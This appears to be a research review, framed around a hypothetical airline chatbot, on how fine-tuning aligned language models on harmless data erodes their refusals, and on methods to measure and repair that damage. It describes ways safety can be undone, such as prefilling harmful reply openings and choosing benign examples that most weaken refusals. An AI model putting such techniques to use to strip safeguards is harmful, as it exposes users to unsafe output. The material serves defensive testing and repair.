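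For another medical model, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, the choice of baseline determines whether safety appears to have improved or worsened. The model gave unsafe answers to 23.9 per cent of the questions, compared with 59.7 per cent for the pretrained Llama it was built from. Li and colleagues therefore call it the exception whose training improved safety, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. This is a fair account of what its makers achieved, but a hospital could have used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead, which gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the questions. Nakao and Takemoto also found the Aloe models less safe than their general counterparts on the robot test.

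In the robot study, the version of Google's medical model MedGemma with 4 billion weights was less safe than its general counterpart, while the 27-billion version was safer than its own. Across all 14 pairs of medical and general models, the medical models broke the rules 3.4 percentage points less often on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Results in other languages

Nearly all the tests so far were in English, although many companies serve customers in several languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on harmless data translated into nine languages. How often the models complied with harmful requests depended heavily on both the language of the training data and the language of the requests. In some combinations, the compliance rate rose fourfold.

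The models' general abilities did not predict these changes, so a bot that still writes good Portuguese may no longer refuse harmful requests in that language. Training in languages other than English often changed the models' internal activity less than training in English did, but these smaller changes could still make a model comply too readily or refuse too much. If Merrow trains and tests its bot only in English, it won't know how the bot treats customers who write in Portuguese.

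### What holds up under better measurement

There is strong evidence that training on harmless data can badly damage an aligned model's safety. Li and colleagues had people label 200 replies, and the automatic judge agreed with them on 91 per cent. Even if the judge was wrong about 9 per cent of all replies, and every error made UltraMedical look worse, the model's rate of unsafe replies would still be over 50 per cent. Other recent work has found similar damage. *SafeTune* (2026), for instance, describes a small clinical assistant whose refusal rate fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent after training on patient consultations.

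The claim that every tuned model becomes less safe is wrong. Qwen3-4B improved after maths and science training, and the 8B models hardly changed.

Small differences from a single run are weak evidence in either direction, because another seed or another set of questions might reverse them. A small change that recurs, like the one Paramkusham found in nearly every comparison, is more convincing.

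### A fair test for a customer-service model

Merrow's test should compare the fine-tuned chatbot with the aligned model it came from, using the same system prompt, retrieved documents and temperature that the chatbot will use with customers. Merrow should run the comparison once without filters, to see how fine-tuning changed the model, and once with them, to see what would reach customers.

The test requests need to resemble what the bot will receive. Choudhari and Singh note in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* that support assistants get emotional, philosophical and hostile messages as well as ordinary ones. For Merrow, a reasonable set would include the cousin's passport, the invented 90-day refund, the traveller without insulin, and questions about airline shares. It would also include general harmful requests and some harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as the question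 about kitchen knives. Merrow should report the results for each group separately.

Some test requests should build up over several messages. In the Japanese medical test by Liu and colleagues, both II-Medical models scored below 4 out of 10 by the third message, lower than their averages over the whole conversation. Merrow should also repeat the test in every language it serves, with requests that a fluent speaker has checked.

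Since replies vary, Merrow should send each request several times. It also needs many different requests to find rare failures. A bot that fails on 1 per cent of harmful requests has about a one in twenty chance of handling 300 different ones without a failure. Two automatic judges, one to check for harm and one to check for compliance, can do the first sorting. Staff should then read the replies on which the judges disagree and a random sample of the rest.

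A researcher who wants to know whether a training method is safe has to repeat the training with several seeds. Merrow only needs to know whether the one model it is about to launch is safe, so it can test that model alone. But if Merrow retrains the bot in the spring, even on the same conversations, it will have a different model and will have to test again.

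## Why training on harmless data can weaken refusals

Merrow's training file covers only bookings and baggage, so it isn't obvious why it should affect what the bot tells someone who wants to travel on a cousin's passport. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which lead to different advice. If any further training weakens refusals, Merrow should train as little as possible. If certain examples cause most of the weakening, Merrow could remove them. If the cause is how the developer did the safety training, Merrow can do little except choose another model.

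### Forgetting

A model stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so training it on new data can overwrite earlier learning, and its refusals may weaken as a result.

Refusals may also be easier to lose than other behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on an earlier theory that models are elastic, meaning that they move back towards their pretrained behaviour when later training disturbs them. According to the theory, this happens because each dataset influences a model's behaviour in proportion to its size, and there is far more pretraining data than safety data. If so, training on any dataset, including Merrow's, could weaken refusals.

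If general forgetting were the whole cause, the model should lose other abilities about as quickly as it loses its tendency to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples from Alpaca, either changing all its weights or using LoRA. They then tested it on the harmful instructions from the 2023 experiment and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

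| Training | Harmfulness rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

When the researchers changed all the weights, 100 examples removed most refusals while the model kept much of its knowledge. After 5,000 examples, its exam score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but it was no more harmful than before. The last row is the most relevant to a company. In that row, the model lost many of its refusals but only three points on the exam, so a test of general ability would have missed the problem.

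Forgetting clearly happens, then, but it doesn't explain why refusals go first.

### The pull between answering and refusing

A chatbot has to help most people and refuse some. Nearly every example in Merrow's file shows an agent helping, so the model may learn to answer more readily in general.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested when training a model to answer harmless requests it would otherwise refuse also weakens its refusals of harmful ones. They reworded harmless Alpaca instructions so that an aligned model would often refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers as the targets. The training therefore overrode refusals without using any harmful content, and LlamaGuard flagged none of the examples.

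After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to a standard set of 520 harmful requests had an average harm score of 2.82, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average was 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca examples and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples.

The effect was large only when the model had refused many of the examples before training and no simple cue set those examples apart. The researchers compared two sets of reworded instructions. The model at first refused 91 per cent of the first set and 94 per cent of the second. It failed to refuse 69 per cent of the harmful requests after training on the first set, compared with 5 per cent after training on the second. The rewording in the second set followed a predictable pattern, so the model could learn to ignore the pattern and go on refusing everything else. Each figure comes from one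 training run, but the gap is so wide that chance is unlikely to explain it.

Harm scores after training were also higher when the model had initially refused more of the instructions. The researchers reworded the same 100 instructions to four different degrees, so that the model at first refused 6, 18, 49 or 88 per cent of them. After training, the harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively.

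On this account, ordinary booking conversations should do little damage, because an aligned model wouldn't have refused them anyway. The risk would come from attempts to make the bot less cautious. Suppose it keeps refusing questions about kitchen knives in hold luggage, and Merrow adds 200 examples in which it answers them. The model might learn an exception for knives. If the examples also cover medicines, lost passports and self-defence sprays, no single exception fits them all, and the model may become more willing to answer everything. Real corrections may weaken refusals less than Wang and colleagues' examples did, because those were designed to provoke refusals.

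### The first few tokens

Each token in a reply depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I cannot" is unlikely to continue with instructions for forging a visa. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals depend heavily on those opening words.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96 per cent of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to 2.1 per cent when researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

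A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its replies begin. Qi and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training does this by comparing the predictions of aligned and pretrained models at each point in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

The consequence follows from how probabilities multiply:

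$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{the rest} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pretrained model has an 80 per cent chance of starting to answer a harmful request, and a 90 per cent chance of carrying on once it has started. The chance of a harmful answer is then 72 per cent. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 1 per cent and leaves the chance of carrying on unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer falls to 0.9 per cent. If Merrow's training then raises the chance of starting to 20 per cent, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 18 per cent, although nothing else about the model has changed.

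Even aligned models often seem to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. In tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. People who write example refusals don't start them with part of a harmful answer, and a model that always refuses at once never gets far enough into a harmful answer for training to penalise the later text.

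If training on harmless data weakens refusals by changing how responses begin, limiting changes to those openings should prevent the damage. The researchers trained two models on three harmless tasks, with and without a strong penalty for changing their predictions of the first five tokens. Before training, the harmfulness rate was 1.5 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8 per cent for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

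| Task | Llama-2, ordinary training | Llama-2, openings protected | Gemma, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Protecting the first few tokens of responses prevented most of the loss of refusals in Llama-2, which is good evidence that much of the damage happens there. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in those tokens, but its refusals barely changed even without protection. Safety training this shallow can be easy to weaken, but not every fine-tuning task weakens it.

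On this account, the start of each reply in Merrow's training file matters most. If every agent in the file begins with "Of course, I can help with that", the training directly affects the tokens that determine whether the model answers or refuses.

Developers can also train models to avoid harmful text later in a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

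### Examples that resemble harmful ones

Some harmless examples do far more damage than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by comparing how examples change a model. A training step on one example also changes the model's replies to others, approximately as follows:

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta),\ \nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

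Here z is a harmless example, z′ is a harmful one, and η is the learning rate. A training step on z changes the weights from θ to θ′. The penalty ℓ is low when the model gives the target reply a high probability, and the gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of weight change that raises the penalty fastest. The angle brackets mean multiplying two gradients number by number and adding the results. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the total is positive, and training on the harmless example also makes the harmful reply more likely.

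He and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were closest to those of ten harmful examples and furthest from those of safe replies to the same requests. They also tried a simpler method, which compared the model's internal state at the end of each example. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had given no harmful answers beforehand, on different sets of 100 examples.

| Set of 100 Alpaca examples | Harmfulness rate after training |
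|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Most like harmful examples, by gradient | 66.5% |
| Most like harmful examples, by internal state | 71.0% |
| Least like harmful examples, by gradient | 3.8% |
| Random lists | 39.4% |
| Random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Random examples rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The two selected sets did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave 65.8 per cent. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. He and colleagues suggest that training on replies that begin "1." may make the model less likely to open with "I'm sorry", which would link their result to the first-few-tokens finding. This is relevant to Merrow because support staff often answer in numbered steps.

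Similarity of gradients can't be the whole explanation. The gradients of the random examples pointed slightly away from those of the harmful ones, so by the formula, training on them should make harmful replies less likely. Instead, the harmfulness rate rose from zero to 13 per cent. The formula describes only a single small training step, and real training takes many.

The results for maths are also inconsistent. Training on 100 random GSM8K examples raised the rate to 41 per cent in one study, but Qi and colleagues measured only 3.3 per cent after training the same model on GSM8K. The two studies used different harmful requests and different judges.

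Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied a different kind of similarity, that between the developer's safety data and the company's fine-tuning data. They suspected that if safety training covers only a narrow range of text, later training on similar text easily weakens its effect.

Since developers don't publish their safety data, the researchers made their own aligned models from pretrained Llama 2. They trained each model on 5,000 safety examples, which were either the most similar to the dataset used in later training, the least similar to it, or chosen at random. The table shows each model's harmfulness rate after the later training.

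| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the best result each time, but the gap between most and least similar was never much more than 10 points. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples helped more, and the 13B model's rate after fine-tuning on SAMSum was then 53.3 per cent. The amount of safety training therefore seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the company's data, and Merrow does not control either.

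The results of the two similarity studies appear to conflict. In the first, examples that were far from safe replies did more damage, while in the second, examples close to the safety data did more. However, one study compared gradients and the other compared internal states, so they used different measures of similarity.

### Scoring each example

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's weights throughout training in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They first trained one copy of the model on harmful replies and another to prefer safe ones. They used the resulting changes in the weights to define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction.

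Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model's safety fell slightly at first and then collapsed.

To find which examples contributed most, the researchers gave each one a score:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_m \left( \langle u_m(z),\, d_m\rangle - \langle u_m(z),\, s_m\rangle \right)$$

Here z is the training example, and m runs over the weight matrices that training changes. For each matrix, uₘ(z) is the change that one training step on z would make, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions. All three are scaled to length 1, so only their direction counts. A high score means the example moves the model more towards danger than towards safety.

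The researchers tested the scores by training separate models on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered from highest-scoring to lowest. For Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness rates were 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 per cent, respectively. Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the rates followed the order of the scores in 10 of 12 settings. The gradient method of He and colleagues predicted harmfulness poorly on the same model and data. The group it rated riskiest had a harmfulness rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 38.7 per cent for its middle group.

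This is the strongest evidence that the examples themselves matter, but it is less clear what the score measures. Training on harmful replies also trains a model to answer without hesitation, so the danger direction may partly reflect a general tendency to answer.

### A path that bends towards danger

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on harmless data, such as Merrow's booking data, may leave refusals intact at the first step but weaken them later. If refusals depend on only a few directions among a model's billions of weights, the first change made for bookings should nearly always miss those directions.

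If the model's weights are pictured as a position on a map, moving east or west has no effect on refusals, while moving north or south damages them. Training always moves the model downhill, towards better booking replies, and at the start that means due east. But the hillside curves, so the downhill direction turns slightly north as the model moves east. Training follows that turn and begins to damage refusals.

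Because the path keeps turning, the northward drift speeds up. If the model is 1 metre north after one minute, it is 4 metres north after two and 9 after three. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so over the same three minutes it goes from 1 to 16 to 81. In the paper's terms,

$$u(\theta^*) - u(\theta(t)) = \Omega\!\left(\lambda\,\gamma^2\,t^4\right)$$

The left side is the loss of safety, where u is the average log-probability the model gives to the desired safe replies, θ\* is the aligned model's weights, and θ(t) is the weights after training for time t. On the right, λ is how sharply safety falls when the weights move in the sensitive directions, and γ is how strongly the task bends the weights' path towards these directions. Ω means that, early in training, the loss of safety grows at least in proportion to what is in the brackets. The weights' drift in these directions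 is proportional to γt², and squaring it gives γ²t⁴.

If this account is right, removing suspicious examples won't reliably protect Merrow, because the danger comes from the shape of the loss landscape. Shorter training should help a great deal, since halving the training time would cut the early damage to about a sixteenth.

The proof applies only if the path bends, which Springer and colleagues did not measure because the calculation takes too much computing power. The proof also assumes that safety depends mostly on a few directions in the model. They found this in the models they tested, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) disputes the assumption.

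The paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable" when its conditions hold, but its results include cases with no damage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.11 for harm on a five-point scale before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either chat summaries or maths. Training all the weights raised the score to 1.77 for summaries and 1.38 for maths. In a June abstract, Turbal, Metevier, Springer and colleagues (2026) make the milder claim that curvature "can" cause such drift.

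The sudden collapse in Qwen3-8B after a period of slow decline looks like what this theory predicts. But the drift in that experiment was fastest at the start, while the theory predicts that drift starts slowly and speeds up. The two studies measured drift in different directions, so the experiment neither directly contradicts the theory nor confirms it.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last one leads to the choice of the next token. According to Guo and colleagues, the middle layers of a fine-tuned model still detect a harmful request, but the final layers no longer turn that signal into a refusal. They call this a failure of safety routing.

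In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 extra examples of refusals and then on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer. The signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for answering grew more and ended up stronger.

The researchers then copied the final layer's activity from the model before Alpaca training into the model after training. This restored 97 per cent of its preference for refusing. The result is only weak evidence about where the decision to refuse is made, because the final layer's activity almost fully determines the first token, so copying it would copy the decision wherever it was made.

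Starting the tuned model's replies with a refusal also cut its harmfulness rate, from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. But the same method works on a pretrained model that never had safety training, so this result doesn't show that the safety training survived. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero, which is better evidence because it suggests that the model had little to relearn.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives the idea some independent support. The researchers interrupted harmful answers partway through with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer.

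Filters may fail differently. When Hossain and colleagues trained filters on harmless data, the internal boundary between harmful and harmless text broke down, so the filters lost the ability to recognize harmful text as well as to respond to it.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether avoiding risky examples would keep a model safe. They used the gradient method to find the 100 Alpaca examples least like harmful ones, and trained the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them. The model's harmfulness rate was 52.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on random examples, so choosing the data carefully reduced the damage but fell far short of preventing it.

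### Whether the loss can be foreseen or avoided

In several of these accounts, refusals weaken at the start of the reply, and the model still recognises harm but answers anyway. The findings differ most on ordinary data. In the matched experiment on reworded instructions, training on the 100 original Alpaca instructions left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as safe as before. In the routing study, training on 100 Alpaca examples removed most of the same model's refusals.

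The most likely reason is that the first experiment used LoRA and the second changed all the weights. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA to train the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples, it did no harm either. In two versions with extra safety training, the rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 11 and 24.5 per cent, but changing all the weights did far more damage to both. For a small training file, the training method may matter more than the file's contents.

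Merrow can foresee some of the risk by scoring each example in its data. Scanning for harmful content would not reveal it, since the reworded examples passed that check completely. Scoring requires access to a model's weights, though not necessarily those of the model Merrow will use. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the risks correctly for the 32-billion-weight version.

Ranking examples by risk doesn't show how much a model's refusals will weaken. Fine-tuning on the riskiest group of Dolly examples produced a harmfulness rate of 71 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 45 per cent in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Part of this difference presumably comes from the models themselves. *Skin-Deep* (2026) describes a way to look for fragile refusals in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning.

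Merrow could also run a simpler check that needs no access to weights, by sending the questions in its training file to the untuned bot and counting the refusals. If the bot refuses many questions that the file trains it to answer, the safety offset study gives reason to worry. A low count is weaker evidence that the file is safe, because under the other accounts, examples the bot would have answered anyway could also weaken refusals.

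Ordinary fine-tuning inherently puts refusals at risk because the company's examples don't train the model to keep refusing. The damage can sometimes be avoided. Gemma stayed nearly as safe as before after all three harmless tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did after LoRA training on two of them. The outcome also varies between models trained the same way. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness rate rose from 6.2 to 44.8 per cent, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose only from 7.3 to 9.1 per cent.

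## Whether safety can be kept or restored

If Merrow still wants a tuned bot, it can try to limit the damage. The developer can make refusals harder to lose before Merrow gets the model, Merrow can change its own training, or someone can repair the bot afterwards. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty repair methods. According to the paper, inventors typically test a method on their own damaged model and score it with their own judge, which makes success rates hard to compare across papers.

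### Before fine-tuning: teaching safety earlier

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests only after it has learned nearly everything else. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) moved part of this work to a new stage between pretraining and instruction training.

The researchers began with pretrained models and about 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them harmful. For each prompt, the model wrote a short document under fixed headings, such as what the user wants, which facts matter, what an answer could lead to, and how best to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and a reply. A larger model filtered out poor attempts, and they trained the original model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction.

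The idea is that safe and useful answers draw on the same knowledge. A woman locked out of her Merrow account and a man trying to get into his ex-wife's account are both asking about identity checks. A model that has learned what the checks are for should be able to help her and refuse him.

The researchers tested whether the gains survive later fine-tuning. They trained the models on about 10,000 general examples with no safety content, and measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded across seven test sets.

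| Model | Pretrained | After mid-training | Mid-training, then general fine-tuning | General fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 11.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 11.6% |

The effect of the reasoning examples depended heavily on the stage of training. When the researchers used them for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, 22.8 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, the same as without them. Mid-training on the same examples cut the figure to 7.5 per cent.

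The later fine-tuning was gentler than Merrow's would be, though, because its examples followed the same reasoning format as the mid-training and the model had written them itself. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does much less harm than training it on someone else's. Zhao and colleagues also tried examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the success rates rose only to between 6.7 and 11.9 per cent. But those are averages over three mixes of data, two of which contained safety examples. The researchers didn't fine-tune on one company's conversations or on a single field, and they made their comparison with pretrained models, not with the finished chat models that Merrow could rent.

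Merrow can't add this mid-training stage to a model that a developer has already finished. It could start from an open pretrained model, but then it would have to do all the instruction training too. For most companies, mid-training is something to look for when choosing a model.

### During fine-tuning: adding refusals to the file

A much cheaper option is to add refusals to the training file, so that some examples train the model to refuse the forged visa request. The 2023 researchers tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, mixing different numbers of safety examples into Alpaca. Each example paired a harmful request with a refusal.

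| Training | Harmfulness rate | Average harm score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 1.29 |
| Alpaca only | 31.8% | 2.47 |
| Alpaca and 250 safety examples | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| Alpaca and 500 safety examples | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| Alpaca and 1,000 safety examples | 22.1% | 1.99 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 250 examples. The results for 500 and 1,000 examples differ by only eight replies out of 330, which could easily be chance, so the extra examples probably didn't make the model worse. But they didn't help any further, and the model still gave about four times as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning.

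Dilution may be part of the reason, since Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and even 1,000 refusals are only 2 per cent of the file. It can't be the whole reason, because the gains tailed off at about the same level in a much smaller file that was half refusals. When the researchers trained the model on 100 openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate was 91.8 per cent. Adding 50 refusals cut it to 26.4 per cent, and adding 100 cut it to 23 per cent.

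The researchers' explanation is that the original refusals came from reinforcement learning with human feedback, while the added examples only train the model to imitate sample refusals. If so, the model may soon learn most of what it can from those samples, and more from the same collection would add little. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

The order of training may also matter. Guo and colleagues brought a tuned Llama model's harmfulness rate back to zero with only ten safety examples. They used a different model, so the order may not explain their result, but Merrow could try finishing with a short round of training on refusals instead of mixing them in.

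Either way, Merrow should write refusals for the harmful requests it expects, such as the one about the cousin's passport, rather than rely on a general collection. It should also include helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the bot may start refusing questions about kitchen knives.

Companies that run their own training can also change the method. In gradient surgery, the training program compares the weight update from a booking example with the update from safety examples and removes any conflicting part before applying it. Seth and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.9 per cent of harmful requests after ordinary training on legal data and 93.6 per cent after legal training with this kind of protection. However, seven other methods that act during training barely beat ordinary fine-tuning and didn't carry over to other model families.

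### After fine-tuning: adding safety back

Once the bot is trained, a company that holds its weights can edit them directly. The simplest edit is addition. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, call their version RESTA. They take an aligned model and deliberately train a copy of it on harmful questions with compliant answers. The difference between the two sets of weights is the safety vector, and they add a fraction of it to the tuned model:

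$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Each θ is a full set of weights, and γ is the strength of the repair. As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights, which are 0.80 and 0.20 in the aligned model and 0.50 and 0.20 in the unsafe copy. The safety vector is the difference, 0.30 and 0. Merrow's training moves the aligned weights to 0.65 and 0.60. With γ at 0.5, the repair adds 0.15 to the first weight, which returns it to 0.80, and leaves the second alone, so Merrow keeps what the bot learned there. With γ at 1, the first weight rises to 0.95, which is higher than the developer set it. In a real model, the same weights affect both safety and the bot's task, and the right strength isn't known in advance.

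Bhardwaj and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had tuned for Chinese, Hindi, English, programming and maths. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent for models tuned with LoRA, and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent after full fine-tuning. On the researchers' own set, it fell from 33.6 to 12.2 per cent with LoRA. This is a less independent test, because they had used 100 questions from the same set to make the unsafe copy.

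SafeLoRA, another method from 2024, restricts the company's changes instead of adding a correction. It also compares an aligned model with an unsafe one, but uses the difference to define a set of permitted directions. It then projects the LoRA update onto them, which means keeping the part of the update that lies along those directions and dropping the rest. In general form, a projection is

$$\Delta W_{\text{kept}} = \Pi\,\Delta W, \qquad \Pi = U U^{\top}$$

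ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to one weight matrix, and the columns of U are the permitted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose an update has three parts, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, and only the first two directions are permitted. The projection keeps 0.1 and −0.2 and replaces 0.9 with zero. This makes the model safer if the third part was weakening refusals, but if that part was teaching the bot how to speak to stranded travellers, Merrow loses that training. A projection also can't reverse a change along a permitted direction, so −0.2 stays even if it undoes some of the developer's safety training.

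SafeLoRA helped only modestly in a direct comparison with other repairs. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B after training it on four tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. SafeLoRA lowered the average share of harmful answers from 47.5 to 40.6 per cent. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell only from 54.8 to 52.2 per cent. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed.

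### Sixteen damaged models and a clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library released in September 2026, to run many repairs under the same conditions. To measure the damage first, they trained four aligned models on harmless data for one epoch with LoRA, in 16 combinations of model and field, and averaged the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests. The table shows the change in the average refusal rate, in percentage points.

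| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Programming | Dolly | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Fine-tuning on maths did little harm, but fine-tuning on Dolly, the closest of the five datasets to general conversation, did a lot of harm to every model. Programming data had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B but left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6 per cent of harmful requests.

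Several repairs then raised that Llama model's refusal rate. Adding a safety vector brought it to 68 per cent, and unlearning, which trains the finished model not to give harmful answers, brought it to 99.1 per cent. The second figure is well above the original 78.1 per cent, so the model may now be refusing harmless requests too. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The clinical assistant, a version of Llama-3.2-3B that lost many of its refusals after training on 8,000 patient consultations, is closer to a real product. It kept most of its medical knowledge. The researchers tried three repairs on it, each at a strength chosen for that method: plain addition of a safety vector, RESTA, and SafeMerge, which blends in safer weights only in the layers where fine-tuning seems to have strayed from the safety directions. They tested the results on HarmBench and AdvBench, two standard sets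 of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Medical exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Plain addition | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMerge | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMerge did best, and it took 4.3 seconds. But it recovered only about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench, and the model still failed to refuse 28 per cent of that test's requests. RESTA improved safety only slightly on one test, reduced it on the other, and lowered medical accuracy by four points. Its good results on Llama 2 evidently don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

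Plain addition of the safety vector worked at a strength of 0.2. At full strength, the model refused only 13.5 per cent of harmful requests and scored 20.7 per cent on the medical exam, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Adding more of a safety vector isn't always safer, because a large enough change damages the model's ability to do anything, including refuse.

A repair can also improve general refusals and miss the harm that matters most to the company. In its finance case, SafeTune trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. The model's refusals of general harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points, but it justified decisions by sex, religion or another protected trait in 95.8 per cent of replies to a fair-lending test, up from 66.7 per cent. Repair raised general refusals to 93.5 per cent, higher than before fine-tuning, but 91.7 per cent of the fair-lending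 replies still gave such reasons. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, lowered that to 83.3 per cent. Judging by the percentages, the test was probably very small, perhaps only 24 prompts, but no lender could use a model with these results.

### A repair to use again

Merrow may retrain its bot every few months, and each new version would need its own repair. Wang and colleagues designed SafeGene to make most of that work reusable. They take an aligned model and a deliberately weakened copy, and train a small LoRA add-on that makes the copy respond to harmful requests as the original does. They keep the add-on only in the layers that react much more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. For each newly tuned model, they use a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer, which sets how strongly the add-on acts there.

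Across five models and four tasks, the share of harmful answers rose from 32.2 to 39.9 per cent after fine-tuning and fell to 28.4 per cent with the SafeGene add-on. Task accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent. On Qwen2.5-7B, 33.8 per cent of answers were harmful with SafeGene, compared with 37.8 per cent with SafeMerge and 40.6 per cent with SafeLoRA. SafeGene's developers made this comparison and ran the rival methods at their default settings.

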